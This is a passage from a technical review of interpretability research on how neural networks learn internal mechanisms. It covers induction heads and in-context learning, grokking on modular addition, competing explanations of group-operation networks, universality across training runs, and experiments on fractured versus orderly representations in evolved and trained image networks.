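N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

tokens. For sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 46 million tokens with 16 sequences per update and about 410 million with 512. The larger batch needs more text but fewer updates, about 780 instead of 2,800. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986 across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, and model size made no significant difference.

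Whether induction heads form depends on the data. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on natural text in sequences of 16 tokens or fewer, no induction heads appeared within a billion tokens of training. They then generated artificial text in which they controlled how often a token recurs ("frequency") and how often it is followed by the same token as before ("reliability").

Heads formed when the frequency was 0.1 and the reliability was 0.9, but not when the researchers swapped the two values, even though both texts contain the same number of repeated pairs. The earlier formula makes this plausible, since with q = 0.02, copying saves about 0.32 nats per token of text in the first case and 0.08 in the second.

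Even a large benefit from copying did not always produce the usual attention pattern. In another experiment, the underlying process chose each token independently of the one before it, and the researchers added repeated pairs. No head developed the pattern, even when frequency and reliability were both 0.9. Other measures detected partial induction-like behaviour, so the models may have learned to use the repeats in a different way.

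Heads that form early in training may not stay in the circuit that copies earlier tokens. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, followed three models with about a billion active parameters each and found that induction heads appeared within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But of all the heads in either the early or the final circuit, only about a third were in both. Some early induction heads turned into attention sinks, which attend to the first token whatever the text contains, and copying no longer depended on them.

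Models can learn to copy without the standard attention pattern. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) describes models trained with a penalty on that pattern. Some still learned to repeat random sequences by reading the information from a neighbouring position. In a different test, resetting the weights of induction heads during training led the model to form more induction heads than usual.

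*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) gave models a built-in component for copying. In models of 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the network developed 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and the modified models copied better. Training on repetitive text therefore favours the ability to copy, while the architecture and any added penalties influence which parts of the model do the copying.

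### Data that favour memory over copying

A model can also predict the next item by remembering facts from training, which researchers call in-weights learning. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) compared this strategy with copying. They showed a transformer eight handwritten characters, each with its label, and then a ninth character to label. Each class of character kept the same label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In "bursty" sequences, the ninth character's class also appeared three times among the first eight, so the network could copy the label instead.

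To see which strategy a network had learned, the researchers tested it on new characters that they randomly labelled 0 or 1, so it could only work out the labels from context. The loss function was the same in every experiment, but the results depended heavily on the data. In-context learning improved as the share of bursty sequences rose and as the number of classes grew from 100 to 1,600 to 12,800. It also improved when one class could have several labels, or when the characters within a class varied more. Most of these changes make memorising harder, and in-weights learning usually declined as in-context learning improved.

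Language models both memorise and learn from context, and word frequencies may help to explain why. A word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1/rank^α with α near 1, so a few words are very common and many are rare. A network trained on equally common classes (α = 0) learned only from context. With α = 1, it memorised the common classes and still used context for new ones. At higher values, in-context learning declined.

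The architecture also mattered, since recurrent networks with the same number of parameters, trained on the same data, did not learn in context. Chan and colleagues measured behaviour and did not look for circuits, so their results are only indirect evidence about induction heads.

### In-context learning that fades

Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) repeated this kind of experiment in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, but trained for up to 50 million steps, about a hundred times as long. Every training sequence was bursty, so copying alone could solve the task. In-context learning appeared as before, but then faded as in-weights learning replaced it, while the training loss kept falling.

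More classes and wider networks slowed the decline, but greater depth had no consistent effect. A moderate penalty on the sum of squared weights seemed to stop the decline, at least for as long as the researchers trained the networks. This suggests that the copying solution needs smaller weights than the memorised one.

The researchers suspect that models eventually rely on memorised labels more than on copying from context because attention never matches the context perfectly, leaving a small loss that memorisation can remove. They did not test large language models, and they note that the large vocabulary and many rare words of natural language should delay any decline in copying.

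A follow-up, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), examined the circuits in a two-layer network and found that the final network uses memory to select a label and attention to copy it from the context. For example, if a character had the label 24 throughout training, the network answers 24 only if that label appears somewhere in the context, though it can be next to a different character.

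During the change of strategy, the second-layer heads stayed almost the same, but the first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous item to attending to the current one. The second-layer heads that had served as induction heads thus became part of a different mechanism, which "finds the earlier match and copies what followed" no longer correctly describes.

The shared second layer also helps to explain why in-context learning appeared at all. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the network stayed on a plateau for a long time, but it learned quickly when the researchers supplied second-layer weights from a network that had finished learning the hybrid strategy. In-context learning therefore emerged partly because it lay close to the path towards the hybrid, which had a lower final loss but which training reached later than the copying circuit.

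The researchers then removed the hybrid's advantage by using the same drawing for the final character and its match in the context, instead of two different drawings. With these data, in-context learning persisted.

### How much in-context learning depends on induction heads

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads might perform most in-context learning in large models, including heads that match similar items as well as identical ones. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (Yin and Steinhardt, 2025) challenges this for few-shot tasks, in which a prompt gives several worked examples and then a new case. One such prompt might pair "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", then end with "up". Literal copying cannot produce "down", because the word does not appear in the prompt.

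Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads, whose outputs encode the task shown by a prompt's examples. When researchers extract this encoding and add it to the model's activations on a prompt with no useful examples, the model often performs the task.

Yin and Steinhardt studied 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters and ablated selected heads by replacing their outputs with average values. Few heads were both induction heads and function vector heads, but heads of each type tended to score high on the measure used to identify the other. An ordinary ablation of induction heads could therefore also remove function vector heads, which encode the task. To separate the effects, they ablated induction heads while sparing the top 2% of function vector heads, and then did the reverse.

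In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads in this way reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function vector heads reduced it substantially. In the smallest model, ablating either kind of head had similar effects.

The result was different for Olsson and colleagues' measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. In models with more than 345 million parameters, induction heads affected this measure more than function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed as models grew. Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers therefore arises because they use "in-context learning" to mean different abilities.

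Yin and Steinhardt's findings are evidence against the broader proposal that induction heads are also mainly responsible for few-shot performance. The findings don't contradict the claims that these heads copy earlier tokens, form early in training and help predict later tokens.

Induction heads may still help function vector heads develop. In the Pythia models, whose developers released snapshots from throughout training, induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function vector heads around step 16,000. Many function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, while no heads changed from function vector heads to induction heads. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models learn the more complex function vector mechanism, but they did not test whether function vector heads would still form if induction heads were suppressed during training.

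The balance also depends on the architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) applied similar ablations to models that gain layers during training and to models that run the same layers repeatedly. Both kinds of model relied more on induction heads than an ordinary model did, both for few-shot tasks and for predicting later tokens.

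## When several mechanisms give the same loss, which does training choose?

Many different sets of weights give a network exactly the same outputs, and therefore the same loss. Some are the same mechanism with its parts relabelled, while others solve the task by different methods. For example, two networks can draw the same image using very different internal features. Which of these solutions training reaches therefore depends on the nonlinear functions, the optimiser, the penalties and the starting weights.

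### Symmetry and privileged axes

Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with all their incoming and outgoing weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged. It also doesn't affect readability, because each neuron still computes the same function.

Rotations are more important. Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream x by multiplying it by a matrix V. Suppose we apply the same rotation R to everything that enters the stream, so that x becomes Rx, and replace each reading matrix V by VRᵀ, where Rᵀ is the reverse rotation. In a transformer without normalisation layers, each layer then receives

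VRᵀRx = Vx

which is what it received before. A feature that lay along one coordinate of the stream may now be spread over hundreds, but the loss is identical. The loss alone therefore cannot favour features that line up with the coordinates.

A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the optimiser treats differently from other directions. The neurons of an MLP layer form one, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. For example, ReLU turns the activations (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we rotate (1, −1) by 45 degrees before applying ReLU, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ, so we can't rotate the activations freely without changing what the network computes. A privileged basis lets features line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee that they will. The tanh networks of Saha and colleagues had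 a privileged basis, but their modules were still rotated relative to the neurons.

The optimiser can also single out axes. Adam, the usual optimiser for transformers, divides each weight's step by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradients, so its first step is about the same size for every weight. If the gradient for two weights is (2, 1), plain gradient descent moves twice as far along the first axis as along the second, but Adam moves equally far along both. If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (2.24, 0), Adam moves in the direction of the gradient. Adam's path therefore depends on the choice of axes, even in the residual stream, where the layers themselves have no preferred directions.

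Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at every step, so it favours a small sum of squared weights. It does not single out any axes, but penalties on the absolute values of the weights or on the number of connections do.

### What unlabelled data cannot determine

Locatello and colleagues (2019) proved a related result in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* for data that come from independent factors, such as the position and colour of an object in a picture. With two or more factors, there are infinitely many ways to re-encode them as new variables that each depend on every original factor but have the same joint distribution.

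In the simplest case, pictures are generated from two independent factors, z₁ and z₂, that each follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The variables (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2 are also independent standard Gaussians. A model that generates pictures from this second pair can convert it back to the first pair internally and produce the same pictures with the same probabilities, so we can't tell from unlabelled pictures, however many we have, which pair is the original.

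The theorem covers only learning without labels and without assumptions about the data or the model, so networks can still separate factors in other cases. Labels can identify the factors, and so can restrictions on how the factors combine to produce the data. For example, Bell and Sejnowski's independent component analysis assumes that the data are a linear mixture of non-Gaussian components, which is enough to recover the components up to order and scale. Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models with the leading methods of the time and found that random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method.

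### Adding numbers by rotation

A network can learn modular addition by different methods, and researchers can work out which one it has learned. The task is to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p. On a clock, p is 12, and 7 + 8 gives 3. In *Where Do Features Come From?*, Edelman, Morwani and colleagues (2023) point out that a person could memorise every such sum, add the numbers and subtract 12, or picture an hour hand and turn it.

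Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained small transformers on modular addition and concluded that the networks add numbers by treating them as rotations. Adding hours on a clock works the same way. Each hour is 30 degrees, so 7 is 210 degrees and 8 is 240 degrees. Their sum is 450 degrees, a full turn plus 90 degrees, or 3 o'clock.

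The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines them with the identities

cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y
sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y

For 210 and 240 degrees, these give 0 and 1, the cosine and sine of 90 degrees. The network then scores every possible answer c by the cosine of the angle between c and the sum. The correct answer, 3, scores 1, but its neighbours 2 and 4 score 0.87, so the margin is only 0.13.

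Using several circles widens the gap between the correct answer and the others. On a second circle, each hour could turn the hand by 150 degrees instead of 30. The correct answer again scores 1, while its neighbours score −0.87. Adding the scores from the two circles gives 2 for the correct answer and at most 1 for any other. A circle's frequency is the number of full turns the hand makes as the numbers run from 0 to p. The frequencies here are 1 and 5.

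The main network of Nanda and colleagues had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons, and was trained with p = 113. Only five of the 56 possible frequencies contributed significantly to its computation. For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula with a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variation in activity, so most neurons each corresponded to a single circle. A sum of five cosines explained 95% of the variation in the output scores.

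Ablation supported this interpretation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores raised the loss substantially. Removing everything else lowered the loss by 70%, so the parts that this interpretation leaves out were slightly harmful.

### From memorising to a general method

The network did not use this method at first. Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest. It soon answered every training pair correctly but failed on the others. Its test accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

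Two measurements showed what happened in between. The restricted loss is the loss when only the five final frequencies remain in the outputs, so it tracks the rotation method. The excluded loss is the training loss when those frequencies are removed, so it tracks memorisation.

During the first 1,400 passes, the excluded loss fell along with the training loss, as the network memorised the pairs. Over the next 8,000, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall, while the training and test losses barely moved. The network was gradually replacing memorised answers with rotation. The test loss dropped only in a third phase, between about 9,400 and 14,000 passes, as the remaining memorisation disappeared. The sudden improvement therefore came after the general circuit had formed. However, the measurements use the final network's frequencies, so they could not have been used to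 predict the change.

Weight decay could explain the replacement. Once a network has memorised its training data, its loss on those data is almost zero, so the penalty on the weights matters relatively more. In a two-layer ReLU network without biases, multiplying a circuit's weights in both layers by √2 doubles both its output scores and the sum of its squared weights. The penalty on a circuit is therefore proportional to the scores it contributes. If two circuits both support the correct answers, relying more on the one that needs smaller weights to produce the same scores reduces the penalty without raising the loss.

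Suppose that a memorising circuit needs one unit of squared weight for each training example, because it must store each answer separately, and that the rotation circuit needs 1,000 units however many examples there are. (These numbers are invented.) Weight decay favours the circuit with the smaller total, which is the rotation circuit with 3,000 examples and the memorising circuit with 500. In both cases, the network still memorises first if gradient descent can reach the memorising circuit faster.

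Varma and colleagues (2023) proposed this explanation, known as circuit efficiency, and used it to predict two further effects. If a network that has already generalised continues training on too few examples, it should return to memorising and lose its test accuracy ("ungrokking"). Near the dataset size at which the two circuits are equally efficient, a network should generalise only partially ("semi-grokking"). *Understanding AI from the Inside* reports that experiments confirmed both. These results are stronger evidence for the explanation than its fit to the original delay, because it implies that the same network should move towards generalising or back towards memorising depending on the amount of data.

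Other results fit the idea that the delay depends on weight size and the amount of data. Nanda and colleagues' networks generalised late only with weight decay or some other regulariser, and with enough training pairs there was no delay. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also cites work in which controlling the size of the starting weights could produce or eliminate grokking.

### Why the general method uses waves

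Weight decay could favour some general method without favouring rotation in particular. Edelman and colleagues tried to explain the preference for rotation using the margin, the amount by which the correct answer's score exceeds the highest wrong answer's score on the hardest example. With sufficiently weak regularisation, training tends towards the largest possible margin for a given total size of weights.

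"Feature Emergence via Margin Maximization" studies a simplified network for addition modulo p. It proves that in every solution with the largest margin, each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights follow cosine curves of a single frequency, and every frequency appears in some neuron. The theorem assumes at least 4(p − 1) neurons that square their inputs instead of applying ReLU, and it uses a less common measure of weight size. The network could also have memorised the sums, so its architecture did not force this solution.

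The theorem describes the best solution but not how training reaches it, which He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*. A neuron's random starting weights determine which frequency it ends up with. These weights contain a little of every frequency, and gradient descent amplifies them all, but the frequency that starts out strongest, with its incoming and outgoing waves best aligned, grows exponentially faster and takes over the neuron. In their experiments with p = 23 and 512 ReLU neurons, each neuron ended up with one frequency, and together the neurons covered all 11.

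The training data explain why waves appear at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) objects that earlier theory assumed waves were relevant, and instead looks for the training-data statistics that dominate the gradient and select frequencies. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) compares these networks with a general theory of classifiers, which predicts that the categories will end up equally far apart, an arrangement that requires p − 1 dimensions for p categories. Networks trained on modular addition instead arrange the numbers in a two-dimensional circle that preserves their cyclic order, so a theory that ignores the relations between categories fails to predict this structure.

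The number of frequencies a network uses depends on its architecture. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) found that one-hidden-layer networks with fixed input codes used all the frequencies. Adding a layer or letting the network learn its input codes greatly reduced the number, which then grew only with the logarithm of p. This helps explain why the transformer of Nanda and colleagues needed just five.

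### The clock and the pizza

Networks that place numbers on a circle can add them in different ways. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) calls the rotation method the Clock and describes an alternative, the Pizza, that works inside the circle.

The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on a circle. On a clock, 7 and 8 add up to 3, and their midpoint lies at 225 degrees. The numbers 1 and 2 also add up to 3, and their midpoint lies on the opposite side, at 45 degrees. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by identifying the line. The method is named after the slices these lines form.

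When two numbers are opposite each other on the clock, their midpoint doesn't determine their sum. The midpoint between 1 and 7 is the centre of the clock, and so is the midpoint between 2 and 8, although the sums are 8 and 10. Using several circles with different frequencies can compensate, because numbers that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. In one Pizza network, keeping a single circle gave 32.8% accuracy and keeping three gave 91.4%.

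The two methods predict different output scores. With w for the angle between neighbouring numbers, the scores for answer c are

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))
Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor in the Pizza formula is small when a and b are nearly opposite on the circle. When Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles in a network with constant attention, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the network's scores, and the Clock formula explained about 75%. In a standard transformer, the scores of correct answers depended much less on the distance between a and b, as the Clock formula predicts.

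The researchers then blended constant and ordinary attention in varying proportions. Networks with little ordinary attention mostly used the Pizza and those with more mostly used the Clock. The transition was sharp, and it occurred at a higher proportion of ordinary attention in wider networks. Ordinary attention probably favours the Clock because the Clock multiplies its inputs, which attention can do, whereas the Pizza needs only absolute values, which ReLUs easily provide. All the networks in this comparison solved the task perfectly, so architecture determined which of two equally accurate methods they used.

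Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that reached 100% accuracy had clearly circular input codes, and the share was between 6% and 12% among those with two to four layers. Some of the others arranged numbers along lines or three-dimensional curves, and Zhong and colleagues did not work out how these networks add.

Later work by McCracken and colleagues disputes how different the Clock and the Pizza are, arguing that both narrow down the answer in the same way. In exact arithmetic, two partial clues can identify a number. For example, 3 is the only number from 0 to 11 that is divisible by 3 and leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 4. In the networks, each frequency gives an approximate clue, because its neurons respond to a set of similar answers. Combining the frequencies leaves one answer.

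Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and conclude that the Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally. They downloaded a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong and colleagues, and examined all the neurons of one frequency together. In both networks, the inputs to these neurons formed the same flat disc, as if the network had added the two positions directly.

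This is good evidence that the networks share an early step. But Zhong and colleagues measured differences in their output, so the networks may still process the disc differently. Whether they use "the same algorithm" depends partly on how detailed the description is.

### Two explanations of one network

Researchers can also disagree about identically trained networks. Modular addition is one example of a group, a set with a rule for combining any two of its elements. Another is the set of 120 ways to rearrange five cards, where combining two means doing one after the other.

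*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that networks learn such tasks by multiplying matrices. A representation assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying two elements' matrices gives the matrix for their combination. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations. For the cards, the simplest useful representations are the "sign" and the "standard" representation. The sign is 1 if the rearrangement takes an even number of swaps and −1 if it takes an odd number, while the standard representation uses 4 by 4 matrices. In the main network, these two explained 84.8% of the variation in the output scores. Replacing neurons with the corresponding entries of the product matrix reduced the loss by 70%.

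Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the setup and found a different mechanism. Suppose the first rearrangement moves the card in place 1 to place k, and the second moves the card in place m to place 5. Together they move the card from place 1 to place 5 only if k = m. A neuron can test this by assigning −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five values of k, and the same numbers with opposite signs to the values of m. The two numbers sum to zero exactly when k = m. There are 25 such tests, one for each pair of places, and together they identify the result. The sets of rearrangements that get the same number are called cosets.

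In 126 of 128 networks, removing all neurons that did not follow this pattern left accuracy unchanged. Replacing ReLU with the absolute value greatly reduced the loss. The coset explanation predicts this, because an absolute value is zero only when the inputs cancel, while ReLU also gives zero for negative sums. Stander and colleagues found no evidence of matrix multiplication apart from the sign, and argued that most of the earlier evidence fitted cosets equally well.

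In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) concluded that both teams had identified real properties of individual neurons but had not fully explained how the neurons work together. In their account, the matrices of a representation shuffle a small set of vectors, and each neuron compares a pair of them. This makes a neuron follow one representation and treat the members of a coset alike.

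Wu and colleagues tested the explanations by turning them into proofs. A program built an idealised network from the explanation, calculated how far the real network could deviate from it, and counted the inputs on which the real network must still be correct. Among 100 networks trained on the cards task, the new explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 and guaranteed nothing for about half. The program based on cosets alone guaranteed nothing for any network, though Wu and colleagues caution that their translation into a proof may have been too pessimistic. Interventions like those of Stander and colleagues can refute an explanation more easily than they can confirm it. When Wu and colleagues repeated them on a network that the coset explanation could not fit, the results went in the same direction as before.

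*Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two accounts as unified, but Wu and colleagues claim to understand only about half of the networks they examined. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives theoretical support for part of what the accounts share. It proves for every finite group that training drives each neuron towards a single representation that cannot be split into smaller ones, if the neurons square their inputs and the network trains on every pair.

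Small weights do not fully explain which representation a network learns. Besides the standard representation, the cards have a "sign-standard" one, also with 4 by 4 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues report that the sign-standard representation performs better for the same total weight, yet networks learned it less often. Wu and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from the number of neurons required. A complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the sign-standard one, and the minimum size of the vector sets correctly ranks how often networks learn the different representations. Some of the networks that their explanation did not fit had higher losses and larger weights than the rest, which suggests that training had reached a worse solution.

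### How similar separate training runs are

Chughtai and colleagues distinguish two versions of universality. Strong universality means that similar training produces the same features and circuits every time. Weak universality means that the solutions all come from one family, but which members of it a network learns can vary.

Their results support the weak version. Across 50 runs on the cards task, differing only in random seed, networks varied in which representations they learned and how many. The sign representation consistently appeared early, and most networks combined it with the standard one, but some learned others. On the groups they tested, transformers learned fewer representations than simpler networks, despite having more parameters.

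*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2024) compared five GPT-2 models trained from different random seeds. It measured how closely each neuron's activity in one model followed that of every neuron in the others over 100 million tokens. Only 1% to 5% of neurons had consistent counterparts across the models. Most of these neurons had clear interpretations, and they fell into a small number of families.

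Matching single neurons is a strict test, because it misses features that two models share but represent along different directions or divide differently among their neurons. The low percentage is therefore compatible with the similarities between whole representations that Simon and colleagues describe. But it means a label for one neuron in a language model usually cannot be transferred to a neuron in another model, even when the models differ only in random seed.

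## Can a network perform well while its internals are disordered?

Networks trained on modular addition can reach the same accuracy by different methods, and the methods researchers have decoded are all fairly orderly. Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, argue that the internals of equally accurate networks can differ much more than this. They compared two networks that draw the same picture, one with orderly internals and one with disordered internals, and suggested that large language models may resemble the disordered one.

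### Fracture and entanglement

Kumar and colleagues propose that training a network for a specific objective, typically by gradient descent, tends to produce representations that are fractured and entangled. They call this the fractured entangled representation hypothesis. A representation is fractured when the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, each active in different contexts, although a single mechanism would do. It is entangled when behaviours that should be independent affect one another. In their example, the neurons that change a person's hair colour in an image generator also change the foliage in the background. The ideal is a unified factored representation, which has one mechanism for each regularity in the data and keeps independent behaviours separate.

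A network can be fractured or entangled without being both. Csordás and colleagues found two largely independent adders in one network, which made it fractured but hardly entangled. The invented network that computes a total and a difference is entangled but not fractured, because its two outputs share both neurons. A network with either fault can still be readable.

### Two networks that draw one skull

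The tidy network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A small network generated each picture by computing every pixel's colour from its horizontal position, vertical position and distance from the centre. A user saw 15 pictures and chose one or more, and the site made the next 15 by randomly altering the networks behind the chosen ones. An alteration could change a weight or add a neuron or a connection, so networks that began small could grow. Users had no set target and chose whatever looked interesting, and one line of descent led to a picture of a skull.

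The neurons used a mixture of functions, including sine waves and the bell-shaped curve

g(x) = 2e^(−x²) − 1

This curve has the same value at x and −x, so a neuron that applies it to the horizontal position produces a left-right symmetric pattern. Any later neuron that receives only symmetric inputs also produces a symmetric pattern. In the skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared between the 20th and 36th steps, long before the picture looked like a skull.

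For a fair comparison, the researchers needed an architecture that contained the evolved solution and that gradient descent could train. When they gave the evolved wiring random weights and trained it, all three attempts got stuck, so they converted the evolved network into an ordinary layered one. They added neurons that pass a value on unchanged wherever a connection had skipped layers, so the converted network performed exactly the same computation. They then gave the same layered architecture new random weights and trained it on the skull's 256 by 256 pixels. After 100,000 steps, its picture looked identical to the original.

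Since the only inputs are pixel positions, a researcher can display a neuron's full behaviour as a picture. In the evolved network, these pictures became symmetric in the early layers, and different neurons corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. Only 24 of the pictures were new, and the rest were copies being passed to later layers. The trained network's neurons showed a patchwork of fine, irregular patterns, and none of its 12 layers before the output appeared to represent the two sides of the skull as symmetric.

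The researchers also varied one weight at a time and redrew the picture. Changing some weights in the evolved network widened the mouth or closed one eye, while the rest of the picture still looked like a skull. In the trained network, changing any weight only distorted the picture. Networks that drew a butterfly and an apple gave similar results, and changing one weight in the evolved apple network swung the stem around the top of the fruit. The researchers chose examples that showed each network at its best and also published the full set.

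Kumar and colleagues checked two other explanations for the trained network's apparent disorder. Networks with only ReLUs also looked disordered, so the unusual mixture of activation functions was not the cause. The second possibility was that a tidy representation might exist along directions other than the individual neurons, as in the tanh networks of Saha and colleagues. Plotting the principal components of each layer made the trained network look only slightly more organised. The team then changed weights along random directions, which again gave sensible variations of the evolved picture and distortions of the trained one. This last check shows that small weight changes can produce many more sensible pictures from the evolved network than from the trained one. It doesn't rule out hidden order in the trained network, because a random direction would usually mix many tidy features together.

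### How far the skull generalises

The experiment is good evidence that a low loss does not guarantee orderly internals. In *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II*, Thomas (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory alone, using the fact that different internal codes can produce the same predictions. This argument shows that training for accuracy permits fractured representations, but it does not establish Thomas's stronger claim that such training systematically produces them.

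The inference from the skull image to language models is much weaker. Every pixel of the skull was a training example, so there were no unseen inputs on which a shared mechanism for both sides could have reduced the error. A language model constantly receives new text, which gives an advantage to mechanisms it can reuse. Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if a network learned two skulls, or eight, or trillions. It might represent symmetry once, or it might accumulate more separate mechanisms while its loss improved.

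The skull was also an unusual target because a compact, symmetric network had originally generated it, so an orderly solution was certain to exist. Nobody knows whether one exists for modelling internet text.

Breeding favoured the property that the weight sweeps measure. For many generations, people selected networks whose altered offspring looked interesting, which rewarded networks that change in sensible ways. The pixel loss does not reward this. The two networks therefore differed in selection pressure and growth history as well as in the algorithm that set their weights.

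Kumar and colleagues call their domain a toy and say they are not claiming that gradient descent must produce disorder. They cite a 2011 study in which Woolley and Stanley ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with Picbreeder images as fixed targets, without people choosing which images to evolve. The resulting networks had more neurons and connections than the original Picbreeder networks. Disorder may therefore depend more on pursuing a fixed target than on whether evolution or gradient descent is used, although a larger network is not necessarily more disordered.

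The researchers' evidence from language models is mostly behavioural. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but answered 10 instead of 9 every time for 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese. The researchers infer that the model used different mechanisms to add different things. But a model with a single mechanism for addition would also give wrong answers if it passed that mechanism the wrong numbers for the birds. GPT-4 answered correctly whatever the objects were, but it could still be fractured, since the skull example shows that a fractured network can produce correct outputs.

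### Later experiments with evolved pictures

Do, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, tested whether gradient descent could find a more orderly solution in a suitable architecture. They kept the evolved network's sparse wiring and retrained the remaining weights from random values. With the right settings, many neurons became symmetric, though the retrained network was less organised than the evolved one.

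In another experiment, the researchers started with a dense trained network and repeatedly removed neurons that behaved almost exactly like another neuron in the same layer, retraining after each round. This reduced one network from 5,477 weights to 343 and left clearer, more symmetric patterns. Other pruning methods that kept the same number of weights did not have this effect, so it mattered which connections remained. Order also peaked at a particular number of layers for each picture and fell off quickly in shallower and deeper networks.

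To measure order, Do and colleagues changed each weight slightly and asked a vision-language model whether the picture still showed, say, a skull. Their score is the fraction of nonzero weights that pass this test. A weight with almost no influence also passes, so a high score does not by itself show that the network has separate mechanisms for the eyes and mouth.

Two other follow-ups come from groups that include members of the original team. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, kept gradient descent and changed the objective. In one version, a helper network tries to compress a neuron's whole picture, which has 65,536 values, into two numbers and then rebuild it. The main network minimises

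L = L(task) + λ L(rebuild)

where L(rebuild) is the helper's average squared error and λ sets its importance. Regular patterns are easier to rebuild, so the second term favours them. In successful runs, the butterfly network's neurons became more symmetric, but the result depended on the random seed, and the butterfly's small body came out slightly less accurate.

The same kind of penalty helped small transformers find a general method for division modulo 97. With weight decay alone, the typical network needed 98,000 steps to reach 99% accuracy on unseen problems. The best version of the penalty cut this to 8,000. Without weight decay, however, only one of eight runs generalised with one version of the penalty. Sheppard and colleagues take the speed-up as evidence of better representations, but they caution that a representation can be uninterpretable without being bad.

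Lehman and Stanley (2026), in *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, asked whether disorder has a practical cost. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of old abilities when a network trains on new data. Their simplest case is the function |x|, which two ReLUs can compute exactly:

|x| = max(0, x) + max(0, −x)

In a hand-built network, a later weight can multiply this sum, so changing that one weight alters the slope on both sides. The researchers trained this network, and others that had learned |x| from examples, on positive inputs only. They moved the target slope from 1 to 0.25 and back in small steps, 20 times, then measured the error on negative inputs. The hand-built network forgot much less than the others. It lost this advantage when the new target was a saw-tooth wave, which does not fit its symmetric design, and it forgot more when the slope changed in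 one large jump.

The evolved pictures gave similar results over 30 cycles. In four tasks, such as opening the skull's mouth, training on one region damaged the rest of the picture less in the evolved networks than in conventionally trained ones. But when the new target was a skull with an X painted on one side, all the networks forgot badly. Giving the evolved networks spare neurons made them forget more, which suggests that the new neurons broke up their organisation.

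These four targets came from changing weights in the evolved networks, so they might have favoured those networks. Lehman and Stanley therefore had an image-editing model draw a different open mouth and a smaller nose. The evolved network kept its advantage on both, although some other edited targets worked less well. Their test also measures entanglement more than fracture. For example, a network with completely separate weights for the positive and negative sides of |x| would forget nothing, because training on one side would not change the other.

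### Three accounts of how language models add

Studies that examine the internals of large models provide more direct evidence, which Sheppard and colleagues consider mixed. Language models internally arrange days of the week and colours in regular geometric shapes, but GPT-5 followed instructions 18.3% less well when its prompts were changed without altering their meaning. Arithmetic is a useful test case because the correct procedure is known and three research teams have described how models add.

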